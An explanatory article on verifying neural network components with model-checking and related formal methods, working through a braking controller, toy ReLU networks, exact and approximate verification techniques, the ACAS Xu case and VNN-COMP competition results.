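# Verifying neural network components with methods from model-driven design: what can be proved without bias

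## What is model-driven verification, and what changes when a component is learned?

Model-driven verification finds errors in a system by analysing a formal model of it, often before the system exists. Engineers describe the system in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, state what it must do and must never do, and run an algorithm that checks the model against these requirements. The practice is part of model-driven development (also called "model-based"), where the same model later serves as the source for the program code. Simulink and SCADE, two graphical modelling languages widely used by designers of aircraft electronics and cars, both have built-in verification tools, according to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*.

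The comparison algorithm is usually a model checker. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Joseph Sifakis, founded the field of model checking in 1981. Their Turing Lecture *Model Checking* describes the technique as determining whether an abstract model satisfies a specification in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time, such as "always" and "at the next step". If the model doesn't satisfy the specification, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a concrete run of the system that shows the failure.

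A verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), Jeannette Wing writes the same task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E, the model M satisfies the property P.

### The workflow on a braking controller

Suppose a vehicle controller has three modes: Clear, Warn and Brake. At every time step, a detector reports either "obstacle" or "nothing". The engineers do not want a single stray reading to stop the vehicle, so they write these rules. An "obstacle" report moves the controller from Clear to Warn. A second moves it from Warn to Brake, while "nothing" returns it to Clear. The controller stays in Brake until the detector reports "nothing", then returns to Clear.

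This is already a transition system, a model made of states and the permitted steps between them. A state consists of a mode and the current report, so three modes and two possible reports give six states. The environment model allows either report at any step, so each state has two successors and the model has twelve transitions.

Next comes the property, "an obstacle leads to Brake within two steps". In temporal logic it reads

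G (obstacle → (Brake ∨ X Brake ∨ X X Brake)),

where G means "at every step of every run", X means "at the next step" and ∨ means "or". The model checker explores the six states and finds a run that violates the formula:

| Step | Report | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | obstacle | Clear |
| 1 | nothing | Warn |
| 2 | nothing | Clear |

The detector reported an obstacle at step 0, and the controller was not in Brake at step 0, 1 or 2. A pedestrian who briefly disappears behind a parked van would produce this run. Driving the vehicle at a wall would never produce it, because the detector would keep reporting the obstacle and the controller would move from Clear through Warn to Brake on time.

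The engineers repair the model by making Warn always lead to Brake, whatever the next report is, and run the check again. An obstacle now leads to Brake in two steps from Clear and one step from Warn, and the controller then stays in Brake, so the property holds in every run. However, a single stray report now stops the vehicle, which the specification allows. If the engineers add the rule "never brake without two successive reports", they will find that no controller can satisfy both requirements, because a run with exactly one report must violate one of them. A major purpose of the method is to find such conflicts early.

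Once the model passes, a code generator turns it into a program. The proof covers only the model, so somebody still has to show that the program conforms to it. Optimisations and renamed variables make this harder because they obscure how the program corresponds to the model. One remedy is to have the code generator also translate the properties into annotations, which a second model checker checks on the generated code.

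Engineers have used this workflow in industry. Miller (2009) describes a translator, built by the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, that turns Simulink and SCADE models into input for several model checkers. In four case studies, model checking found errors in early requirements and designs, sometimes years before engineers could have tested the final code on a rig. Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, add that the method works on real systems when automated tools properly support it. In both papers the developers are reporting on their own tools, but the systems they checked were industrial.

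### A neural network takes over as the detector

Suppose the detector is a radar that reports "obstacle" if anything is nearer than forty metres. An engineer could write that rule into the model in one line. Then suppose the manufacturer replaces the radar with a camera and a neural network.

A neural network is a function that sends an input through a series of layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

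zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ. The most common σ in verification work is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A network that classifies has one output per label, and its prediction is the label with the highest output.

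Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give a network small enough to work through on paper. It has two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0) the hidden values are 1, 1, 4 and 1, and the outputs are 4 and −9. If y₁ stands for "obstacle" and y₂ for "nothing", the network reports an obstacle. Kwiatkowska and Zhang set the task of proving that y₁ is at least y₂ for all inputs between −1 and 1. Here a look at the formulas is enough. A ReLU never gives a negative number, so y₁ is never below zero and y₂ is never above it. That is a proof about infinitely many inputs, and it took no tests. (It also reveals that this toy would make a useless detector, since "nothing" can never win.)

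The proof about the controller still holds when a network delivers the reports, because the model allowed any sequence of reports. But "obstacle" in the formula always meant a reported obstacle, and the safety of people in front of the vehicle depends on real ones. The engineers therefore also need to show that the network reports an obstacle whenever something stands in the road. They could justify this claim for the radar from a rule and the physics of the sensor, but for the network it depends on training, and several assumptions behind the workflow no longer hold.

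### What the learned component takes away

The most basic loss when a component is learned is the design model. Formal methods assume that one can determine what a system does from how people designed it. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, point out that this assumption fails for machine learning, where the design determines how a system learns but not what it will learn. A trained network with frozen weights is still an exact mathematical object, more exact than many design documents, but it lacks a separate description, written by people, of what the component was meant to do at each point. As Seshia and colleagues note, the object of the proof also changes if the network keeps learning in use, so the verification has to change with it.

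When a component is learned, the complete requirement is lost along with the design. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects. Nobody can write down a human as a set of pixel values. Cheng, Huang and colleagues met the same obstacle in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, which deals with networks that compute driving information directly from camera images. The specification has to characterise the input as constraints, which is difficult.

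Researchers therefore fall back on partial specifications of the form "if the input lies in the set X, then the output lies in the set Y". The most common is local robustness, which requires that the decision stay the same for all inputs within a stated distance ε of one given input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show why this matters with a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the classification from a red traffic light to a green one. But proving local robustness does not show that a network reports every pedestrian. Khlaaf and Ryan object that nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which the decision ought to stay constant, and they doubt that such proofs support any clear safety claim. Their objection is strong for a camera in traffic but weaker for a network with a few well-understood inputs, and they call the method promising where a precise specification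 already exists.

Wing attributes part of the difficulty to the words "for all". A classical proof covers all values of a variable or all runs of a program, whereas people expect a learned model to work only on data that resemble the data it will receive in use. She proposes writing the task as D, M ⊨ P, where D states the assumptions about the data explicitly, but someone still has to specify what the unseen data will look like.

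A learned component is also harder to understand and repair. The controller's rules fit in a paragraph, and when the check failed the engineers could see which one to change. A ReLU network is a program too, in a sense, because each ReLU is an if-then-else statement that passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Wing describes a deep network, crudely, as a complex structure of such statements that a human would be unlikely to write. The toy network has four ReLUs and so at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations of branches. A network with a thousand has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and Cheng and colleagues mention camera networks with millions of neurons. A counterexample to a network is an input with a wrong output, and the error cannot be traced to a single weight. Engineers can retrain the network, but retraining may change every weight, so they must prove again whatever they had proved about the old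 network.

The last difference is size. The braking controller had six states, while a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, which gives 256¹⁰²⁴ possible images, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. This comparison is slightly unfair to model checking. The blow-up in the number of states is a long-standing problem in the field, and Clarke writes in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality* that it is impossible to avoid in the worst case, but that clever data structures and search algorithms still make it possible to verify systems with astronomical numbers of states. These methods benefit from regularities that human designs tend to have and that are less common in trained weights.

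The search for a bad state also changes when the component is learned. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) explains that in a program made of discrete states, the question of whether a bad state is reachable concerns the length of the path to it. A plain layered network has no long paths because every input passes through the same fixed number of layers. The difficulty comes instead from how wide the range of inputs is.

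A network can also be given directly to an ordinary model checker. The tool FANNet did this, but state explosion limited it to small networks. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (2023) reports cutting the time overhead by a factor of up to 8,000, which allowed the analysis of networks with about 80 times more parameters. The gain is impressive but relative to a small starting size, and the test cases were networks for health data and aircraft collision avoidance, not camera images.

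The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still counts the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved issue. It describes the choice between hand-written and learned components as a trade-off, since hand-written components are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better.

### Sound, complete and approximate answers

No tool can try 10²⁴⁶⁶ images one by one, so verifiers for networks reason about whole sets of inputs at once, often approximately. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. A verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish would always give the right answer.

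Many tools give up completeness for speed by over-approximating, which means they compute a set that contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. In the toy network, suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1. Then x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so z₁ lies between 0 and 2, and the same goes for z₂. A tool that tracks only these ranges computes that y₁, which equals z₁ + 3z₂, lies between 0 and 8. But z₁ and z₂ cannot both reach 2, because z₁ does so only if x₂ is 1 and z₂ only if x₂ is −1. The true maximum of y₁ is 6. The tool can therefore prove that y₁ stays below 9, but not that it stays below 7, although both are true.

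Safety proofs rely on the fact that the computed set can err only by being too large. If it contains no dangerous states, neither does the smaller set of states the system can really reach. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) proves that users of its method can interrupt the computation at any point and still get a set that encloses every reachable state.

The drawback is that when the large set touches the danger zone, nobody knows whether the alarm is genuine. For an environment like city traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect over-approximate models to produce so many false alarms that the verification becomes useless in practice.

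### Three ways to adapt the workflow

Researchers have taken three approaches. The first is to check that the trained network's outputs meet a given condition whenever its inputs meet another. The second is to check the network within a model of the surrounding system, against a property of the whole system. The third is to check a simpler model that stands in for the network, and then show that the result also holds for the network.

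For the braking vehicle, the direct check might establish that small changes in the brightness of a given photograph never turn "obstacle" into "nothing". The system check would take a property such as "the vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every object", which, as Seshia and colleagues stress, engineers can state without mentioning the network. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, takes the system-level approach because a formal specification for a perception component is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. A stand-in for the network might be a table that gives, for each distance, the reports that the network may produce. The model checker could handle such a table easily, but the reliability of its result would depend on whether the table is right.

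The routes can be combined. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes using sonar. The vehicle's developers verified both the networks that interpret the sonar data and aspects of the whole system.

### What "unbiased" can mean

"Unbiased verification" has no settled definition, and "bias" already has technical meanings in this field. The constants b in each layer of a network are called biases, which have nothing to do with prejudice. Guidance from the University of York uses "biases in the network" for cases where a network reacts differently to an increase in some input than to an equal decrease. Apart from these technical uses, people who turn to formal verification often hope for a verdict without bias, which can mean at least three different things.

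A verdict can be unbiased in the sense that it does not depend on which tests somebody picked. This is the traditional argument for model checking. *Neural Model Checking*, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, describes the method as checking whether every execution satisfies the specification, which gives formal guarantees that testing does not. In the braking example, the steady wall was an unintentionally biased test, and it did not affect the model checker's verdict. The choice of specification can still introduce bias, however. Someone who chooses a single photograph around which to prove robustness is again choosing a test case, although the proof also covers inputs close to that photograph.

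A verdict may also be unbiased in the sense that the verifier's own assumptions and errors do not skew it. Wing's D is one such assumption, and she asks how anyone can trust it when it may repeat what the model's builders assumed. Verifiers also make mistakes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a trial of eight software verifiers on 912 benchmark programs, with 900 seconds for each. Most of the verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong, which amounts to more than a fifth of the definite verdicts. Such errors are hard to notice because, according to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), evaluators usually have no independently established right answers to compare a verifier's output with, and rely on indirect heuristics.

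Finally, "unbiased" may describe the network's decisions rather than the verdict on them, meaning that the network does not discriminate between groups of people. Wing uses it in this sense when she explains fairness with the question "Are the system outcomes unbiased?", and *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) is part of research seeking formal proofs of fairness. Fairness has several reasonable definitions, some of them incompatible, so a proof always applies to a particular definition.

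A verifier can give an unbiased verdict on a network whose decisions are biased. A sound verifier that covers every permitted input can prove that a lending network is robust to small errors in the applicant's stated income, yet the network may still refuse women it would accept if they were men. Given a fairness property to check, the same verifier could expose this bias by returning two applicants who differ only in sex but receive different decisions.

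## How can a property of a trained network be proved?

To prove a property of a trained network, a verifier has to show that every input meeting one condition leads to an output meeting another. If f is the network, X the set of inputs that meet the precondition and Y the set of outputs that meet the postcondition, the claim is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

Most verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an x in X whose output lies outside Y. Showing that none exists proves the claim.

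VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, states its tasks in this form. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a network, a property made of a precondition and a postcondition, and a time limit. A file in VNN-LIB, the field's standard language, specifies the property by describing a counterexample to the desired behaviour. A tool answers "sat" (satisfiable) if some input fits the description and "unsat" if none does, so "unsat" means that the network has the desired behaviour.

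Local robustness fits this form easily. Take a classifier with one output per label, an input x₀, and the label c that has the highest output at x₀. The network is locally robust at x₀ within distance ε if

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j.

The precondition is a box centred on x₀, and the postcondition is a list of linear inequalities. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the inputs are colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and ε is 1/255, so each of the 3,072 colour values may independently move up or down by one brightness step. The definition does not require c to be the right label, so a network can be provably robust around a photograph it misclassifies. It also does not specify which photographs to check. That choice can bias the verdict, as a later section discusses.

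Engineers can write other properties in the same form. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Their "if-then" properties require the estimate to be in an expected range when the sensor readings are in given ranges. The benchmark for networks that predict the size of a database query's result requires monotonicity, meaning that the larger of two inputs must produce the larger output.

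Early versions of VNN-LIB could not express some properties that people wanted to prove. One team needed to compare a network's output with a range that depended on the input, so it added a connection that carried the input through to the output. Another team built the physical laws of a power grid, which involve sines and cosines, into the network itself. Such workarounds are legitimate, but the tool then verifies a modified network, so somebody has to check that the modification preserves the original question. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the language in December 2025 on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the new version allows several networks in one property, and every benchmark in that year's main track came with a version in the new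 language.

### Exact encodings

Each ReLU has two phases. It is active if its input is positive, inactive if its input is negative, and counts as both if its input is zero. Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then decide whether any input that produces those phases is a counterexample.

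A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods at work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

To prove that y is at most 1, an engineer searches for an x with y > 1 in each of the four combinations of phases.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible x | Value of y | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x | no |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x | no |
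| active | active | only 0 | 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 | no |

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. A person can see at once that the network computes the absolute value of x, but a verifier has to work this out. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, and practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

One family of methods uses techniques from satisfiability solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true. The solver fixes the phases one by one and checks after each choice whether a counterexample is still possible. If it isn't, the solver skips every case that shares those choices. It can also record the combination of phases that caused the contradiction and avoid it for the rest of the search. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, works this way.

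Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, an influential early solver, in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classical method for linear programs, and delays case distinctions as long as it can. At first it treats the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated variables and uses simplex to find values that satisfy the remaining linear constraints. It then looks for ReLUs whose output is not max(0, input), corrects one of the two values, and uses simplex again to fix any linear constraints this violates. The solver splits a ReLU into its two phases only if that ReLU keeps needing correction, so it often never has to split most of them.

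A mixed-integer encoding leaves the case distinctions to general optimisation software. Suppose a ReLU has input z, output p, and known bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a switch variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ z, p ≤ u·a, p ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force p to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force p to equal zero, so the inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. In the example, the software would maximise y under these constraints and report a maximum of 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake applied mixed-integer programming to the robustness of networks in 2019.

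The bounds l and u strongly affect the running time. If a tool can show that l is not negative, the ReLU is always active and needs no switch. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks and first computes tight bounds for the intermediate layers.

### Bounds instead of cases

Bound propagation avoids case distinctions by computing, layer by layer, lower and upper limits for every value. The simplest version uses intervals, as in the previous section. In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2]. The tool cannot conclude that y is at most 1, because the intervals do not record that both terms depend on the same x.

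Linear bounds keep this information. On [−1, 1], the graph of ReLU(x) lies below the straight line that joins its end points, and the same is true of ReLU(−x):

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The x cancels, so the right-hand sides sum to exactly 1 for every x, which proves the property without splitting into cases. For general bounds l and u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Letting the switch a in the mixed-integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same line, so linear bounds amount to the exact encoding without the integer constraint that makes it hard to solve.

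The lower bound on y depends on the choice of slopes. For any slope s between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least s·x, and for any slope t in the same range, ReLU(−x) is at least −t·x. Adding these inequalities gives y ≥ (s − t)·x. With s = 1 and t = 0, this shows only that y is at least −1. With equal slopes, it shows that y is at least 0, which is the true minimum. A real network has thousands of such slopes, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent, taking small repeated steps that improve the bound. The α in its name refers to these slopes.

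Abstract interpretation is the general theory behind this kind of reasoning, and it predates neural network verification. The analyst chooses a family of shapes that a computer can handle easily, such as boxes. For each operation in the program, the analyst defines a step that turns one shape into another without losing any possible value. For a network, the analysis starts with a shape containing all permitted inputs, passes it through the layers, and ends with a shape containing all possible outputs. Interval propagation is the case where the shapes are boxes.

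Many tools use zonotopes, shapes that describe every value as a sum of shared and private uncertainties. In the example, ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + 1/4 plus a private error of at most 1/4 in either direction, and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + 1/4 plus an error of the same size. The shared x/2 terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/2 plus or minus at most 1/2, so y lies in [0, 1] and the proof succeeds. The French tool PyRAT and the Munich tool CORA use zonotopes. The tools nnenum and NNV use star sets, which can represent a ReLU exactly if the tool divides the set wherever the ReLU changes phase.

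### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a tool can divide the problem into parts and compute new bounds for each. Intervals failed on the whole range from −1 to 1. If the tool splits the range at 0, the first term is zero on the left half and the second term is zero on the right half. The intervals then give [0, 1] on both halves, which proves the property.

Where the tool splits affects how much work the proof takes. If it had split at 0.5, the right part would have passed, but the intervals would have given an upper bound of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on the left part. Splitting the left part again at −0.25 would have given upper bounds of 1 and 0.75, completing the proof with three pieces instead of two. On a large network, a long series of poor splits can lengthen a proof from minutes to days.

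A tool can also split on the phase of a neuron instead of the range of an input. The network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang from the previous section is a good test, because intervals gave an upper bound of 8 for y₁ although the true maximum is 6. Its output is y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The linear bounds give

y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + 3(x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4,

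which is at most 7. This is better than 8 but still too high. Now split on the phase of the first ReLU. If it is inactive, it contributes nothing and y₁ is at most 3(x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which never exceeds 6. If it is active, it contributes exactly x₁ + x₂, and the bound becomes 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3, which also never exceeds 6. One split has closed the gap.

Branch and bound repeats these steps on a list of subproblems. The tool computes a bound for a subproblem and removes the subproblem if the bound proves the property there. Otherwise it splits the subproblem and replaces it with the two parts. If the list becomes empty, the property holds for the whole input set. For a ReLU network, the method is complete if the tool splits on phases and solves the final linear pieces exactly, because there are finitely many phases to fix.

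Tools also look for counterexamples, because a single bad input disproves the property. NNV first runs a fixed number of simulations. If these find no violation, it tries a coarse over-approximation, then a finer one, and finally an exact analysis where possible. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a deliberately simple baseline, first runs an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, then tries linear bounds without splitting.

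The entrant SobolBox relies mainly on search. It spreads sample points evenly over the input set, adjusts the most promising ones to produce more extreme outputs, and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The range covers only outputs that the search has reached, so a violation may lie outside it.

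### Refinement in model checking and in networks

Model checkers can similarly start with a coarse answer and improve it. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, begins with a small model that over-approximates the real system, so a proof for the small model also covers the system. If the model checker finds a counterexample, it checks whether the real system can perform the same run. If so, the error is real; otherwise, the run shows where the small model is too coarse, and the tool refines it there.

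The repaired braking controller, in which Warn always leads to Brake, can be simplified by merging Clear and Warn into one state called "not braking". When the detector reports an obstacle, the merged state may lead to Brake, as Warn does, or back to itself, because Clear leads to Warn. The small model therefore allows a run in which an obstacle stays in view and the vehicle never brakes. The real controller cannot perform this run, because it goes from Clear to Warn in one step and to Brake in the next. The tool separates Clear and Warn again, and the property holds.

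Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz applied this idea to networks in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020). Their method merges neurons instead of states. It rewrites the network so that increasing a neuron's value can move the output in only one direction. It then merges neurons of the same kind and picks the new weights so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. Any upper bound proved for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original.

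Here is a small case. Let a and b lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(a + b).

The true maximum of y is 3. The tool merges the two neurons by taking the larger weight for each input, which gives ReLU(2a + b), and counting the result twice. The merged network has a maximum of 6, which is enough to prove that y is at most 7. If the target is 4, the tool finds the counterexample a = b = 1, where the merged network outputs 6 but the original outputs only 3. This counterexample is spurious, so the tool undoes the merge and checks again.

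Branch and bound refines a rough answer by dividing the set of inputs or phases while keeping the network unchanged. The number of subproblems grows, and the tool has to prove every one of them. Abstraction refinement checks the whole input set in each round, using a reduced network that grows back towards its original size. This saves work when a much smaller network suffices for the proof, but in the worst case the tool restores every neuron and the earlier rounds are wasted. Spurious counterexamples also play a larger part in abstraction refinement, because the tool uses them to choose which merger to undo. Branch and bound can split whenever a bound is too loose, even without a concrete input.

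### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

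A claim that a counterexample exists is easy to check if it includes the phase of every ReLU at that point, because a single linear program can then confirm or refute it.

The problem is hard because a network can encode the logic puzzle 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the example clause is false, which happens only for a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. The network has one such neuron for each clause, and its first output y₁ is 1 minus their sum, so y₁ equals 1 only if every clause is true.

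The network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. For each variable x, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is zero only if x is 0 or 1. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these expressions. The property to verify is that no inputs between 0 and 1 give both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. This property holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast and correct on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly.

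Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used this kind of translation to build a VNN-COMP benchmark of 100 networks with known answers. For half of them, the property to be proved has a counterexample. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 properties that hold. The networks are small for the competition, with at most 35,000 parameters (weights and constants).

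NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. If the input set is small, most ReLUs are stable, meaning that they keep the same phase for every permitted input. The tool never has to split a stable ReLU, so the difficulty depends mainly on the unstable ones. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen exploit this in ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes.

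Developers can also train networks that are easier to verify, but solving the exact problem still takes a lot of computing. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method of this type and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of these runs, or 5%, ended without an answer. The rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between the networks. One classifier classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the tool proved that it was both correct and robust for 66.0%. Such training therefore makes proofs possible on a useful scale, but some properties remain undecided when the time runs out.

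### The aircraft networks of 2017

The best-known early application of Reluplex was to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 networks to replace a very large table of manoeuvres, and Katz and colleagues checked these networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

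Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties. One requires that the network not advise carrying on when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. An engineer can write this precondition as ranges of distance, angle and speed. Nothing comparable exists for a pedestrian in a photograph, which is why these networks have served as a test case ever since. However, a proof of this property covers only a single decision. The next section addresses whether a series of such decisions keeps two aircraft apart over time.

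According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. VNN-COMP now applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to one network, for a total of 186 instances, and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved every instance. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer, Vibecheck, did. Part of the progress is due to hardware, since most tools now use graphics processors, but nnenum solved every instance in 2025 on 64 ordinary processors.

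All the complete sets of answers agree that 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not. The competition applies the first four properties to every network, so a property may fail because it does not suit the situation for which the network was trained, rather than because the network's advisories are dangerous.

### What the tools achieve in competition

VNN-COMP gives a broader picture than any single case study because the organisers run all the tools themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Eight teams submitted a tool in 2025, and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, which each needed votes from at least half the participants, and the extended track had 9, which each needed only one vote.

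The networks range in size from about 100 parameters, for the smallest ones that encode logic puzzles, to 138 million for the image classifier VGG-16, which takes 150,528 input values. The two vision transformers, which share their general design with modern language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

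A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. An answer of "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. A tool therefore needs fifteen correct answers to make up for one mistake, so the scoring rewards caution. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a concrete input. The organisers run the network on this input, and if the output violates the property, the violation counts and the tools that reported a proof were wrong. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but it leaves a false proof undetected if no competing tool finds a counterexample.

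The results for one tool, α,β-CROWN, show which problems are within reach. The percentages are the share of instances solved within the time limit.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% | 95.2% |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 100% | 100% |
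| Image classification (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators include the largest networks in the table, but they have only five inputs that can vary, so a tool can cover the input set by dividing it into small boxes. With 3,072 inputs this is infeasible, because cutting each range in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The tool has to split on neurons instead.

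The seemingly large improvement on CIFAR-100 is only a rough measure of progress, because the organisers do not keep the instances fixed from year to year. They list benchmarks for tracking progress over time as a future idea. The percentages are also a poor guide to how a tool would perform on an engineer's own network. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes the images that a basic method could already verify, which makes it harder than everyday use. But the participants vote on the benchmarks and may tune their tools to them, which makes the results look better.

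The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 92%. PyRAT followed with 79% and NeuralSAT with 78%. Kaulen's baseline SuperSimple solved 46%, so nearly half of the instances need no elaborate search.

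The counts of incorrect answers need more care because the organisers scored the competition twice in 2025. They accepted only counterexamples that violated the property exactly on the organisers' machines in one scoring, and allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding in the other.

| Tool | Incorrect, 2025 (exact) | Incorrect, 2025 (with tolerance) | Incorrect, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
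| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The exact scoring in 2025 missed errors. On the 200 instances of CIFAR-100, it credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 violations. These add up to 219, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. When the organisers allow a tolerance, the scoring also counts 19 answers against NNV. One of NNV's methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. On a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification properties, the exact scoring credited SobolBox with 795 proofs, although α,β-CROWN had found violations of 647 of the 1,080 properties. At most 433 properties could hold, so at least 362 of SobolBox's proofs were false, but the exact scoring penalised it for only 21 answers.

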